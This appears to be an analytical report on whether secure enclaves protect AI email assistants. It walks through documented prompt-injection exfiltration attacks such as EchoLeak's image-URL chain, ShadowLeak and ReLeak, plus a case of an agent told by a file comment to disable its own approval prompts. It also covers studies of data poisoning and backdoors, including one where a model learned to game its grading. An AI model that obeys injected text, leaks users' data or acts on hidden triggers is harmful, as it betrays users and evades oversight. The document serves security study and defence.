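An assistant can also violate strict noninterference when nothing is wrong. If the user asks it to tell her plumber when a payment will arrive, the right answer depends on what the bank wrote. Any assistant that uses one person's mail to answer another's will violate the condition. *Noninterference and nondeducability*, a set of course slides from Purdue University, calls the condition "often too strong" even for a password, since a login page has to respond differently to a right and a wrong one. Real systems need exceptions, and according to the slides,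 it is impractical for programmers to write them all out.

Goguen and Meseguer allowed one kind of exception, which they called channel control. Under this weaker policy, *G* can interfere with *v* only through a set *A* of permitted commands. A perfect enclave offers a guarantee of this form. Let *G* be everyone whose data is in the mailbox, let *v* be anyone outside, and let *A* contain the commands that send mail, search the web and answer the user. What is inside the enclave can then affect what outsiders see only through *A*, but the policy does not limit what passes through *A*.

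Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives the example of a device that encrypts network messages. The body of each message goes through an encryption unit, while the address goes through a bypass because it has to stay readable. The policy allows information to cross the device only through those two components, and Rushby notes that specifying what the components must do is a separate problem. A faulty bypass that copied message bodies into the address field would still comply with the policy.

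The model in the email assistant plays the same role as that bypass. An engineer can specify a bypass in a few lines because it must copy only the address, but nobody has a comparable specification for handling a person's mail. Goguen and Meseguer thought it "unnecessarily dangerous" to allow trusted processes, which are subsystems permitted to break the general policy, without stating precisely what each may do. An assistant with mailbox credentials and a send tool is close to being a trusted process.

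Noninterference can also express integrity, which requires that the stranger's email have no effect on what the assistant does. Hardy's compiler failed this kind of test, and Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally relate freedom from confused deputy attacks to information-flow integrity in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. Dongol points out that a useful agent violates classical integrity by design. For example, it pays the amount stated on an invoice, which an attacker may have written. Some recent work, including *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), therefore compares an agent with a reference version that never obeys untrusted text and counts only the leaks that the reference version would not have.

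### Four kinds of attacker

Forough and colleagues divide an agent's attackers into four classes, from weakest to strongest, and describe what confidential computing can do about each.

| Attacker | Powers | What confidential computing covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, external attacker | Writes documents and tool replies that the model reads; observes its visible behaviour | Secrecy of data that stays inside the enclave | Malicious content, and unsafe plans that the enclave executes faithfully |
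| A2, compromised co-tenant | Runs software on the same hardware; measures timing and cache use | Partial protection against direct reading of memory | Many side channels |
| A3, malicious infrastructure operator | Controls the hypervisor, scheduling and storage | Secrecy of inputs, model and memory; integrity of the measured code | Availability, honesty of outside services, data that has left the enclave |
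| A4, compromised agent | Feeds false context to other agents; forges or replays messages | Attested identity and authenticated channels | Whether an authenticated agent is telling the truth |

The stranger belongs to class A1 and the server's operator, who controls the whole machine, to class A3. Confidential computing is strongest against the operator but does nothing to stop the main method of the stranger, the weakest attacker on the list. Forough and colleagues write that protected memory does not stop an injected agent from leaking data "through its own outputs or tool calls".

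They trace this to where an agent's authorization comes from. In a conventional service, typed interfaces and narrowly scoped credentials determine what a caller may do. An agent's effective authorization depends partly on ordinary language in the system prompt, the user's request and the conversation so far. An attacker can therefore change what the agent does through the meaning of a message, whatever its origin or format. They write that there is no way to "sign your way out" of a malicious instruction in natural language.

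Attestation has no expected value to compare an incoming email with, because the user cannot list in advance the messages she is willing to receive. The same words can also be harmless or hostile depending on the situation. For example, "Please send me the contract" is an ordinary request from the user's lawyer but an attack from someone impersonating him. A signature helps by showing who sent the email, but a lawyer can still forward a hostile document without noticing.

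The difficulty grows when one agent delegates work to another. Each agent can attest to its code, so the user can learn which software ran at every step. But the agents pass her original request along as text, and any of them may misread or alter it. Forough and colleagues know of no standard mechanism that proves the final action stayed within what she authorized.

### When the assistant has to talk to others

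Companies call it private inference when a model runs so that only the user can read her prompts and its answers. This promise largely holds for a model that only summarises messages, because the summary returns to the user's device and the server deletes its copy.

An agent also has to communicate with other parties. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find a specialist for the condition in her test results. The assistant could search for just a medical speciality and a town, but it might also include her diagnosis, her age and half of her doctor's letter, perhaps because more detail brings better results. The search company can read everything in the query, so the extra detail would leak her medical data even though there was no attack and the enclave worked perfectly.

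From this point on, her privacy depends on how the model behaves and on the people who trained and instructed it. Those people may work for the company that runs the search engine and profits from detailed queries. A developer could also instruct the assistant to report certain kinds of content to the company or to a government, and the enclave would protect that assistant like any other program. Law, competition and whatever outsiders can learn about the software limit such instructions.

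Strangers can exploit the same openness. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- the agent has access to private data;
- it reads untrusted content, meaning any text or images that an attacker could control;
- it can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

An enclave removes none of these three conditions. Email alone can satisfy all of them, since the same mailbox holds the secrets, receives the attack and can send the secrets out in a reply.

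Willison's list is a test only for data theft. A manipulated assistant with no way to communicate externally could still delete the user's mail. The list also does not predict how often an attack succeeds. It is useful because removing any one of its conditions prevents the theft, however persuasive the attacker's text is.

### An enclave with no way out

The user could keep the data from the stranger by letting nothing leave the enclave except an answer on her own screen. Lampson called the general rule total isolation. Under it, a confined program may not call any other program, and he judged it "quite impractical".

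A sealed assistant could still summarise the mail and draft replies for the user to send herself, but it could not search the web, accept an invitation or send a reply on its own. The answer on her screen could still leak data. Willison counts loading an image or offering a link as external communication, because a web address can contain stolen text. The app that displays the answer would have to refuse images from addresses the model had written, and the user would have to be wary of links.

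*30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (Willison, 2026) discusses a milder version of this trade-off, OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits the outbound network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI warns in its documentation that hostile instructions in an uploaded file or a saved copy of a web page can still affect the answers. Its head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was "not meant for everyone" because it removes some functionality. A sealed email assistant would have the same weakness. It could not send the bank's letter to the stranger, but it could tell the user that an urgent bill had arrived when none had.

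The egress rule provides the containment, and ordinary code can enforce it on any server. The rule would stop the stranger equally well if the assistant ran without an enclave. An enclave protects the rule by preventing the operator from quietly switching it off and letting the user check that it was in the software she attested.

Lampson also proposed a less drastic rule called masking, which lets the caller determine everything the confined program puts into its legitimate channels. For an email assistant, the user would approve each message before it went out. The assistant stays more useful under this rule, but the protection depends on the user paying attention. Willison describes a test published by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused a coding agent's actions. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and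 only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic published the figure in support of its automated alternative, and commands are harder to judge than emails. Still, the result suggests that people who have approved many requests are poor at noticing a dangerous one.

### Measuring the prompt and the filter

A provider can include the system prompt in what it measures, as Meta does for WhatsApp, so that an insider cannot secretly replace the instructions with worse ones. The measurement does not affect how the model weighs those instructions against text that arrives later. For example, an instruction never to obey anything in an email makes the model less likely to obey one, but a hash proving that the instruction was present does not make the model any more likely to follow it.

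The same goes for filters. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves to users that an agent's response passed through a particular guardrail, a program that screens inputs and outputs. The guardrail runs in an enclave inside a public, measured wrapper. The developer's agent is loaded afterwards and stays secret. For each response, the enclave signs a report containing the measurement and a hash of the question and the response. In simulated attacks, the researchers altered the guardrail's code, the report and the response, and verification caught every change.

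The guardrails were much less reliable than the proofs. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies harmful text, found only 54% of the unsafe examples in a test by Jin and colleagues. The test covered offensive and dangerous content, so it is weak evidence of how well a filter would catch prompt injection. But it shows that a proof can be valid even when the filter misses almost half of the unsafe examples. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety, and point out that a dishonest developer can study the public guardrail and look for ways around it.

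### Attested tools

Tools are another source of text for the model. Many agents connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a separate server offers the tools and describes them to the model. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) identifies three fields from that server that the agent frameworks pass into the model's input word for word, without validating them: the tool's description, the descriptions of its arguments, and its response.

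*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) defines tool poisoning as an attack in which the operator of a malicious server hides instructions in a tool's name or descriptions. Running the server in an enclave does not prevent this, because the operator can obtain a valid attestation report for a malicious description as easily as for a harmless one. If an auditor has approved the measured software, the client can use attestation to reject every other version.

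An audit helps less with the response. Even an uncompromised search tool returns web pages that strangers wrote, and an uncompromised mailbox tool returns their emails. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) proposes signed messages for MCP, adding the server's identity, the time, a nonce and an authentication code to each one. The client can then check that the message came from that server, is recent and has not been replayed or changed, but a search result that contains an attack can pass all of these checks.

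### The Consortium's case for agents

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035*, a submission to the US standards institute, claims more broadly that running MCP servers in attested enclaves mitigates three threats to MCP: shadow servers (which run without the organisation's approval), tool poisoning, and confusion attacks. It says specifically that this prevents the poisoning of tools and their configuration. It also predicts confused deputy attacks, in which a compromised agent tricks a cooperating agent into sharing data, and attributes them to a lack of authentication backed by attestation.

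Much of this is right if the attacker controls the machine or the network. A client that requires a known measurement will reject a shadow server. A cloud administrator cannot rewrite the description of an audited tool in memory, steal the agent's keys or substitute another program under its name. Bursell (2026), in *Protecting Agentic AI Workloads with Confidential Computing*, makes the Consortium's case in these terms, worried that someone who controls the machine could steal an agent's private key and use all the powers its owner delegated to it.

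The claim about tool poisoning holds only for tampering by outsiders. It fails when the server's own operator poisons a tool, unless someone has audited the code, and it doesn't cover hostile text in a response from an unpoisoned tool.

Whether the claim about confused deputies holds depends on how the attacking agent went wrong. Replacing its code changes the measurement, so the other agents can refuse to deal with it. But an agent that runs the expected code and has read a hostile web page still has a matching measurement, and the others will trust it. Hardy's original deputy, a compiler at Tymshare, would also pass this test. The compiler was the right one, unmodified, and the operating system had correctly identified it as the program asking to write the file, so stronger proof of its identity would not have prevented the billing records from being overwritten.

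The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Securing the Agentic Future*, which summarises its submissions to the US and British governments, more carefully says that the technology addresses "several" of the risks it lists. One of those risks is memory poisoning, in which hostile content enters an agent's long-term memory and takes effect later. The protections it describes are encrypted memory, attestation, hardware-backed identities, controlled release of keys and private handling of prompts, none of which examines the content itself. Bursell goes further and concludes that owners can be sure nobody has compromised their agents or exfiltrated their data, which follows if the host is the only danger.

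One recommendation in the response to NIST would help against the stranger. The Consortium advises organisations to run agents in sandboxes that limit what the agents can do, and to harden those sandboxes with enclaves. The limit on actions could stop the bank's letter from leaving, and the enclave would protect that limit from the operator.

The response also acknowledges that enclaves block many security monitoring tools, which work by inspecting a program's memory from outside, so organisations need other ways to watch their agents. On an ordinary server, the cloud provider's monitoring might notice a bank letter being sent to an unknown address, but with an intact enclave, only software the user has placed inside can look for it before it reaches the mail provider.

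## What do documented leaks and experiments show?

Security researchers have carried out attacks like the stranger's on commercial assistants. Neither the researchers nor the vendors described these assistants as running in enclaves, so any claim about what an enclave would have changed is inferred from how each attack worked.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, including Word, Outlook and Teams. When an employee asks it a question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats for relevant material and adds what it finds to the model's input. Only people inside the organisation can ask Copilot questions, but anyone can send an employee an email, and Copilot may retrieve that email along with the internal documents.

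In January 2025, after about three months spent taking Copilot apart, researchers at the firm Aim Security found a way to steal data through it. They called the flaw EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the discoverers' own account. Ravia's team now belongs to Cato Networks, which, like Aim, sells protection for AI systems and so gains from alarming findings, but Microsoft accepted this one and repaired it. The attack went as follows:

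1. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like normal business and contains instructions for the model. Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injection lets it through.
2. Some time later the employee asks Copilot a work question, and Copilot retrieves the email together with internal material. The employee need not have opened it.
3. The model follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in its input and writes an answer containing an image, with that information inside the image's web address.
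4. Copilot is supposed to remove outside links before the employee sees the answer, but its filter does not recognise every form of link, and this one stays in.
5. The employee's browser displays the answer and tries to fetch the image. It accepts images only from domains that Microsoft has approved. One approved domain hosts a Teams service that fetches other web addresses on request, and the image's address points there. The Teams service contacts the attacker's server and hands over the stolen text.

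The employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image. Anything in the model's input at that moment could leak, including the earlier conversation, retrieved documents, and the names of the user and organisation.

Copilot could draft an email, but the employee had to approve and send it. In that respect it was safer than the email assistant, which had a send tool, yet displaying an answer on the employee's screen was enough to leak the data. Ravia compares the malicious email to an unprivileged program that gets a privileged one to open files for it, which is close to what Hardy described at Tymshare.

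Microsoft rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In its database entry *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the flaw as command injection, a category that predates language models.

Microsoft took five months to repair the flaw. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim, called the delay very long for a flaw of this kind and attributed it partly to the problem's novelty. Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said the flaw had not affected any of them.

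Microsoft's statement did not describe the fix in detail. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, reports that Copilot now strips embedded images and the form of link used in the attack from incoming external content. It also reports, secondhand, that Microsoft introduced options to keep external messages out of Copilot's input in some contexts. That July, Microsoft (2025) described its general approach without naming the EchoLeak attack. The company assumes that some injections will succeed and tries to prevent them from doing harm. When Johann Rehberger, an outside researcher, reported an earlier leak through images, Microsoft blocked that route with a fixed rule in ordinary code and then did the same for certain untrusted links.

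All of these changes restrict what reaches the model or what its answer can do. The model still processes the email and the employee's question as one sequence, which Gruss considers the basic design flaw.

If Copilot's model and search had run inside a flawless enclave, the email would still have arrived by ordinary delivery, and the answer would have travelled over an encrypted connection to the employee who asked for it, as intended. The employee's own browser requested the image and a separate part of Teams forwarded the request, so the last step of the leak happened outside any enclave around the model. The enclave's measurement would have confirmed that the expected software was running, including the filter with the gap. An enclave could have changed how the repair reached customers, because a customer who compared measurements would have seen the software change that spring and would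 have had to accept each new version before using it.

### Later leaks and their routes

Microsoft lists four ways for stolen data to leave an assistant: images that load automatically, links that a user clicks, tool calls, and covert channels. A manipulated model could create a covert channel by, for example, calling or not calling a tool, which leaks one bit if the attacker can observe the effect. The leaks that researchers have published since EchoLeak mostly use the other, cruder methods.

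ShadowLeak was an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that browses the web to write reports. Researchers connected Deep Research to a Gmail account and sent that account an email with instructions hidden from human readers. The agent searched the inbox for sensitive data, added the data to a web address, and visited that address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

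In EchoLeak, the employee's browser made the first outgoing request. In ShadowLeak, the request came from the provider's side, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no record of it. ShadowLeak is the published case closest to the email assistant because the data left from the place where an enclave would be. Running the agent in an enclave would have hidden the stolen data from the host but not from the attacker.

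Developers often respond by limiting the destinations an agent can reach. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent that works on a user's files, allows outbound web traffic by default only to a list of domains, to stop injected instructions from sending data elsewhere. Willison (2026) describes how the security firm Prompt Armor still got files out through Anthropic's own API domain, which was on the list. The weakness resembles the one in EchoLeak. Destinations on the list are approved by name, but a shared service can pass data from one user to another. Attesting the destination would not have helped, because in both cases the agent or browser had reached the genuine approved service.

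Willison also covers a Microsoft agent that researchers compromised in May 2026. The agent could send messages containing external images, and opening one could leak data. Microsoft's file store, OneDrive, can create download links that work without a login. A manipulated agent could leak such a link, and the attacker could then download the whole file. The agent only has to leak the link, so the file itself doesn't have to enter the agent's memory, whether or not that memory is encrypted.

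On 3 December 2026 the team behind EchoLeak published three more attack chains against Microsoft 365 Copilot, which also use an email to steal data without a click (Simonovich, 2026, *ReLeak*). The victim never opens the email (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). The data got out through an image's address, a link in a saved file, or code, according to *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which relays the news site BleepingComputer. Microsoft fixed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November.

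AIAIAI.FYI adds that a sandbox's documented block on outbound traffic failed. ReLeak therefore differs slightly from a leak through a permitted channel, because a rule forbade the traffic but the software let it through. The difference hardly matters for the enclave, since a sandbox with a faulty block still has a valid measurement.

Two other Copilot flaws came to light between EchoLeak and ReLeak. SearchLeak, from June 2026, required the victim to click a link. According to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), the attack could expose emails, files and one-time login codes, and phishing filters would have had trouble catching the link because it led to a real Microsoft domain. In August, the security firm Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, which used malicious links and hostile content planted in Copilot's long-term memory. TechRadar's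 *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft also patched CoSnitch on its servers.

The large number of findings about one product may partly reflect how many researchers study it. Still, each time Microsoft closed the routes it knew about, researchers found others. Faisal quotes the ReLeak team as concluding that "too little progress has been made."

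### Looking for a case inside an enclave

The strongest evidence would be a published case in which a manipulated model leaked data from a working, attested enclave. Papers that cover both enclaves and model manipulation tend to take their examples from one or the other. Forough and colleagues, for example, open their survey of enclaves for agents with EchoLeak as proof that manipulation attacks are more than hypothetical, but EchoLeak did not target an enclave deployment.

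Dongol analyses five published attacks. Three target agents: EchoLeak, which leaks data through ordinary actions; a banking task from a test suite; and a flaw in GitHub Copilot, where a comment in a source file instructed the agent to switch off its own approval prompts and run a command. The other two target enclaves. In one, a sample program for encrypted connections trusted a value supplied by the host. In the other, the host of the Secret Network blockchain simulated a confidential transfer and learned whether the sender could afford it. Both enclaves contained conventional programs and no language model.

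A simple experiment is missing, in which a researcher takes an agent that leaks on an ordinary server, moves it into a CVM without changing anything else, and repeats the attack. If the mechanism works as described, the agent should leak about as often as before. The closest study measured leakage under controlled conditions without an enclave.

### A secret string in ten agents

Leaks are hard to define in real incidents, because the same fact may be appropriate to share with a tax office but not with a shop. *Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by hiding one clearly marked secret string in an agent's data and telling the agent never to disclose it.

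The researchers built a simulated office with four tools, for email, notes, a calendar and cloud storage, and filled it with 64 everyday entries plus the secret. They built ten agents from six language models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. All six models ran as agents that were given written instructions for calling the tools, and four also ran in versions that their developers had trained for tool use. In the system prompt, the researchers told each agent to keep the secret, drawing the wording from a pool of 2,000 variations so that the result would not depend on a single phrasing.

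The attacker in the study could plant text in one tool but could not alter the model or its system prompt. The user then made a harmless request, such as asking for the topic of a meeting, and the agent read the planted text while carrying out that request. The 20 scenarios differed in which tool held the hostile text and which held the secret. Each agent faced 100 attempts per scenario, spread over 14 attack strategies.

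Evertz and colleagues represent a session as a transcript (*x*<sub>sys</sub>, *x*<sub>usr</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>n</sub>) of the system prompt, the user's request and the agent's successive steps. They count a leak when the secret string *s* appears word for word in a step *a*<sub>i</sub> that the attacker can observe. This definition misses secrets that a model paraphrases. The researchers defend it as a minimum standard, since an agent that can't protect one labelled string is unlikely to do better with information whose sensitivity depends on context.

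Every agent leaked under at least one kind of attack. For comparison, the researchers also placed the secret in every tool and asked for it directly. Most models leaked it 1% to 7% of the time, but Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 leaked it 39% of the time. The attacks multiplied these rates by 1.3 to 8. Models trained for tool use usually leaked somewhat less. Larger models often leaked more, and the smallest seemed safer mainly because they were bad at using the tools. Defences reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it.

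The researchers counted an attack in these trials as successful if the secret appeared in the model's answer. The rates therefore measure how often a model reveals a secret. To steal one, a real attacker would also need a way to retrieve it from an answer that only the user sees. The researchers excluded the roughly 10% of trials in which a tool failed, which makes the agents look slightly more capable and the attacks slightly more effective than they would be in use.

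A smaller demonstration covered the full attack, from the malicious email to the stolen data. The researchers connected two Llama 3.1 models to Gmail and Google Drive and put a four-digit password in a document. An email told the agent to find the document and mail its contents to the attacker. An attempt counted as a success only if the email the agent sent contained the password. The attack worked in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the other two the agent used a tool incorrectly.

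These models date from 2024, so the percentages should not be read as rates for the assistants on sale now. Results vary a lot with the model and the task. In Irarrázaval's public challenge, for example, every attack on a newer model failed.

The study's more lasting finding comes from testing two models with and without a tool. Evertz and colleagues first tested them without tools and put the secret in the system prompt. Then they gave each model one tool and put the secret in the tool.

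| Model | Leakage without tools | Leakage with one tool |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 14.6% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 22.4% | 63.0% |

Without tools, neither model leaked anything in response to 100 harmless questions, so both could keep the secret when nobody was attacking. The researchers suspect that developers train models to behave safely and to use tools in separate steps, leaving a gap between the two.

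The comparison is less clean than the table suggests because the secret's location changed along with the tool, the attacks had to change to fit, and the one-tool test used 8 trials of each attack per tool while the other used 100. All the one-tool trials included an attack, so they don't test Evertz and colleagues' claim that tools increase leakage even without an attacker. The rate did almost triple for the larger model, and the figures support the conclusion that a model's record at keeping secrets in conversation is a poor guide to how it will behave once it has tools.

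The study did not use an enclave, but the inference about enclaves seems safest here because the researchers controlled every part of the system and the attack did not depend on the host.

### How often attackers do this

A working demonstration of an attack is not evidence that criminals use it. Microsoft and Aim said they knew of no customer harmed through EchoLeak, and Cato said the same about ReLeak. Microsoft describes indirect prompt injection as one of the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to it. But those reports reflect what researchers look for and submit, some of them in the hope of recognition or business, not how often attacks occur in real traffic. Microsoft also has an incentive to overstate the threat, because it sells a detector for prompt injection, and an incentive to understate it, because its own assistant is a frequent target.

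The absence of known victims is only moderately reassuring. The most suspicious thing an employee would see after EchoLeak was a missing image, and ShadowLeak could bypass every log that the user's employer keeps. The provider is best placed to detect past thefts because it can search its servers for the planted emails and odd requests. Microsoft's assurance about EchoLeak presumably rests on such a search. If the service ran in enclaves, the provider could not search for this evidence from outside them.

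## Does an enclave protect the model's weights from poisoning and copying?

The attacks described so far used text that the model read and did not target its weights. An attacker can also try to alter the weights so that the model misbehaves, or to copy them. Preventing alteration matters most to the people who rely on the model, while preventing copying matters most to the company that paid to train it. An enclave helps with both, but only after it has loaded the weights, and it mainly protects them from the host.

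### A poisoned file with a valid hash

Suppose the user of the email assistant downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and runs it in her CVM. She adds the hash of the weights to the chain of measurements that her key service checks. If the server's operator later changes even one number in the file, the hash no longer matches and the key service withholds her mailbox credentials. This protection is useful because an operator who could edit the weights could plant a backdoor without sending her an email.

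The hash only identifies the file she received, so if someone poisoned the model before she downloaded it, the enclave will attest to the poisoned version and run it. She may not notice the poisoning when she uses the model, either. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoored open-weight agents that make a hidden tool call when an ordinary-looking cue appears, without changing the answer the user sees.

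### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a certain percentage of a model's training data. Large models therefore seemed fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their data is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

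They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the usual ratio for efficient training, and some of the smaller sizes also on half or double that amount. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They ran every combination with three random seeds, which produced 72 models. They chose a backdoor that was easy to measure, in which the model writes gibberish after a trigger phrase and otherwise behaves normally.

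The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents but did with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a smaller dataset). Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the result, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones.

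Writing gibberish is much simpler than finding a bank letter and mailing it to a stranger. Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complex behaviour needs more poison, or whether the backdoors survive the safety training that developers apply before release. In one experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. The study therefore doesn't show that 250 web pages could corrupt a commercial agent, though it does undermine the idea that a bigger training set reduces the danger.

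### Clean data that strengthens the poison

A developer might check a suspicious batch of data by training a small model on that batch alone and seeing how the model behaves. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where the batch would pass this check but a model trained on the full dataset would still acquire a backdoor.

In the main experiment, a model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, Qwen3-8B, on these lists, and it never answered in German afterwards. Then they added 100,000 lists written for other users, without the German instruction. The model trained on the mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same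 number of steps still had no effect, so the longer training does not explain the change.

In a training set of 30,000 examples, the German rate unexpectedly peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned. It was zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned.

A second experiment produced harmful behaviour. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading criterion under a system prompt that told it to. Developers sometimes train with such prompts so that the model learns to do this only when asked. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers under that prompt were misaligned, up from 4.3% before training. When the poisoned examples were mixed with clean ones and made up a fifth of the data, the rate rose to 15.7%. The model trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time under a normal prompt, so an ordinary safety test would have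 missed the difference.

Clarke and colleagues think the clean data supplies a contrast. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always appear together, and training tends to attribute the hidden trait to the task, which is the stronger signal. The clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. They express this in a simple regression model, where the share *L* of the trait that appears when someone uses the trigger in conversation is

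*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*<sub>p</sub> + *c*/(*a* + *q n*<sub>c</sub>))

Here *n*<sub>p</sub> and *n*<sub>c</sub> are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants *a* and *c* represent the resistance to attributing the poisoned behavior to the task and to the trigger, and *a* is much smaller than *c*. If *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, *L* is 0.03 with 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. The formula fits the experiment well, but the researchers chose the constants for illustration, and it doesn't explain why very large amounts of poison sometimes work without any clean data.

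The experiments used two small language models and an image classifier, and the language models were only fine-tuned, so nobody knows yet whether the effect occurs when a developer trains a large model from scratch. The result still complicates attestation. An auditor could approve two datasets separately, and an enclave could prove that a developer trained on exactly those two, but the combination could still produce a backdoor that neither audit found.

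### Searching finished weights

If auditing the data is unreliable, someone could examine the finished model instead. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct backdoor triggers from the weights. For backdoors with a fixed output, it caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. Triggers were harder to reconstruct when the backdoor made the model write insecure code, which can take many forms. The scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of the six models with this kind of backdoor. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

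This is useful evidence for the email assistant's user, who could scan a model of that size before loading it. A clean result would make a backdoor less likely but wouldn't rule one out. Even better scanners may not remove that uncertainty. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, for one class of deep networks, a dishonest trainer can produce backdoored weights with almost the same statistical distribution as honestly trained weights. An examiner with the complete weights and unlimited computing power would then do little better than guess. The theorem doesn't show that the same is true of language models, but it does mean that inspecting weights can't be guaranteed to expose a backdoor in every kind of network.

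### Signatures, logs and rebuilt models

Because a model's behaviour is hard to check, developers have put more work into provenance, the record of where a model came from. The simplest form is a signature on the hash of the weights, which proves who published the file. With a public log, a publisher who wants to give one victim a special version also has to list that version where anyone can see it.

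WhatsApp's Scam Alert is a small model that runs on the user's phone and looks for fraud. Cloudflare signs a record containing the hashes of every version, the record goes into a log that nobody can edit afterwards, and the app won't load anything that doesn't match. Meta acknowledges that these steps leave open "a more fundamental question": how anyone can verify that the model looks only for scams. It therefore gives the weights to outside researchers, who can test them on their own inputs. Meta loses little by sharing a small fraud detector, but a company that sells access to a large model usually wants to keep the weights secret. That secrecy also keeps out the independent examiners who could support the company's claims about integrity.

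Reproducible builds let outsiders check ordinary software by comparing hashes, but this method doesn't work for model weights. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) points out that training the same model twice on the same data gives different weights, and that very few organisations could afford to repeat the training. Users therefore have to trust the developer's claim that the published data produced the published model. Attested training could eventually shift that trust to the hardware and whoever verifies its reports.

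*PoTS* (2025), short for Proof-of-Training-Steps, proposes a check that takes less computation. An auditor repeats individual training steps with the developer's data batch, settings and random seeds, then compares the resulting weights with those the developer reported. Any difference beyond rounding error suggests that the developer did something undeclared. The method should catch a developer who secretly adds data, but it misses poison in the declared data, such as text from a tampered web page, because the auditor trains on the same poison and gets matching weights.

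A model's provenance also has to remain traceable after the model is changed. Many companies fine-tune a published model before using it, which gives the file a new hash with no visible connection to the old one. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) looks for patterns in the weights that persist through such changes and show which model another was derived from. The user could then learn whether her assistant derives from a well-known model, and whether to suspect it if researchers later find a backdoor in the original. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cautions, however, that identifying a model's origin does not certify that its behavior is benign.

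### Weights that only an enclave can decrypt

Enclaves do more to keep a model's weights secret than to prevent poisoning. Forough and colleagues note that the provider of an ordinary cloud server can read the weights as easily as the user's data.

The developer encrypts the weights before uploading them, and a key service elsewhere releases the key only to a confidential virtual machine (CVM) whose attestation report passes every check. Someone who steals the disk or a backup, or copies the CVM's memory from the hypervisor, gets only ciphertext.

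The arrangement depends heavily on genuine attestation reports. An attacker with a forged report, which TEE.fail made possible, could request the key from the key service and decrypt the whole model. The developer could then change the key, but the attacker would still have the decrypted copy. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* reports one company's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", but the interposer attacks of 2025 contradict it.

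Even if the hardware is flawless, the serving software has to hold the decrypted weights to answer queries. An attacker who takes over that software from inside the enclave can read the weights and then needs only a way to send them out. Paying customers can also try to copy the model without breaking in, by using the answers they receive.

### Learning a model from its answers

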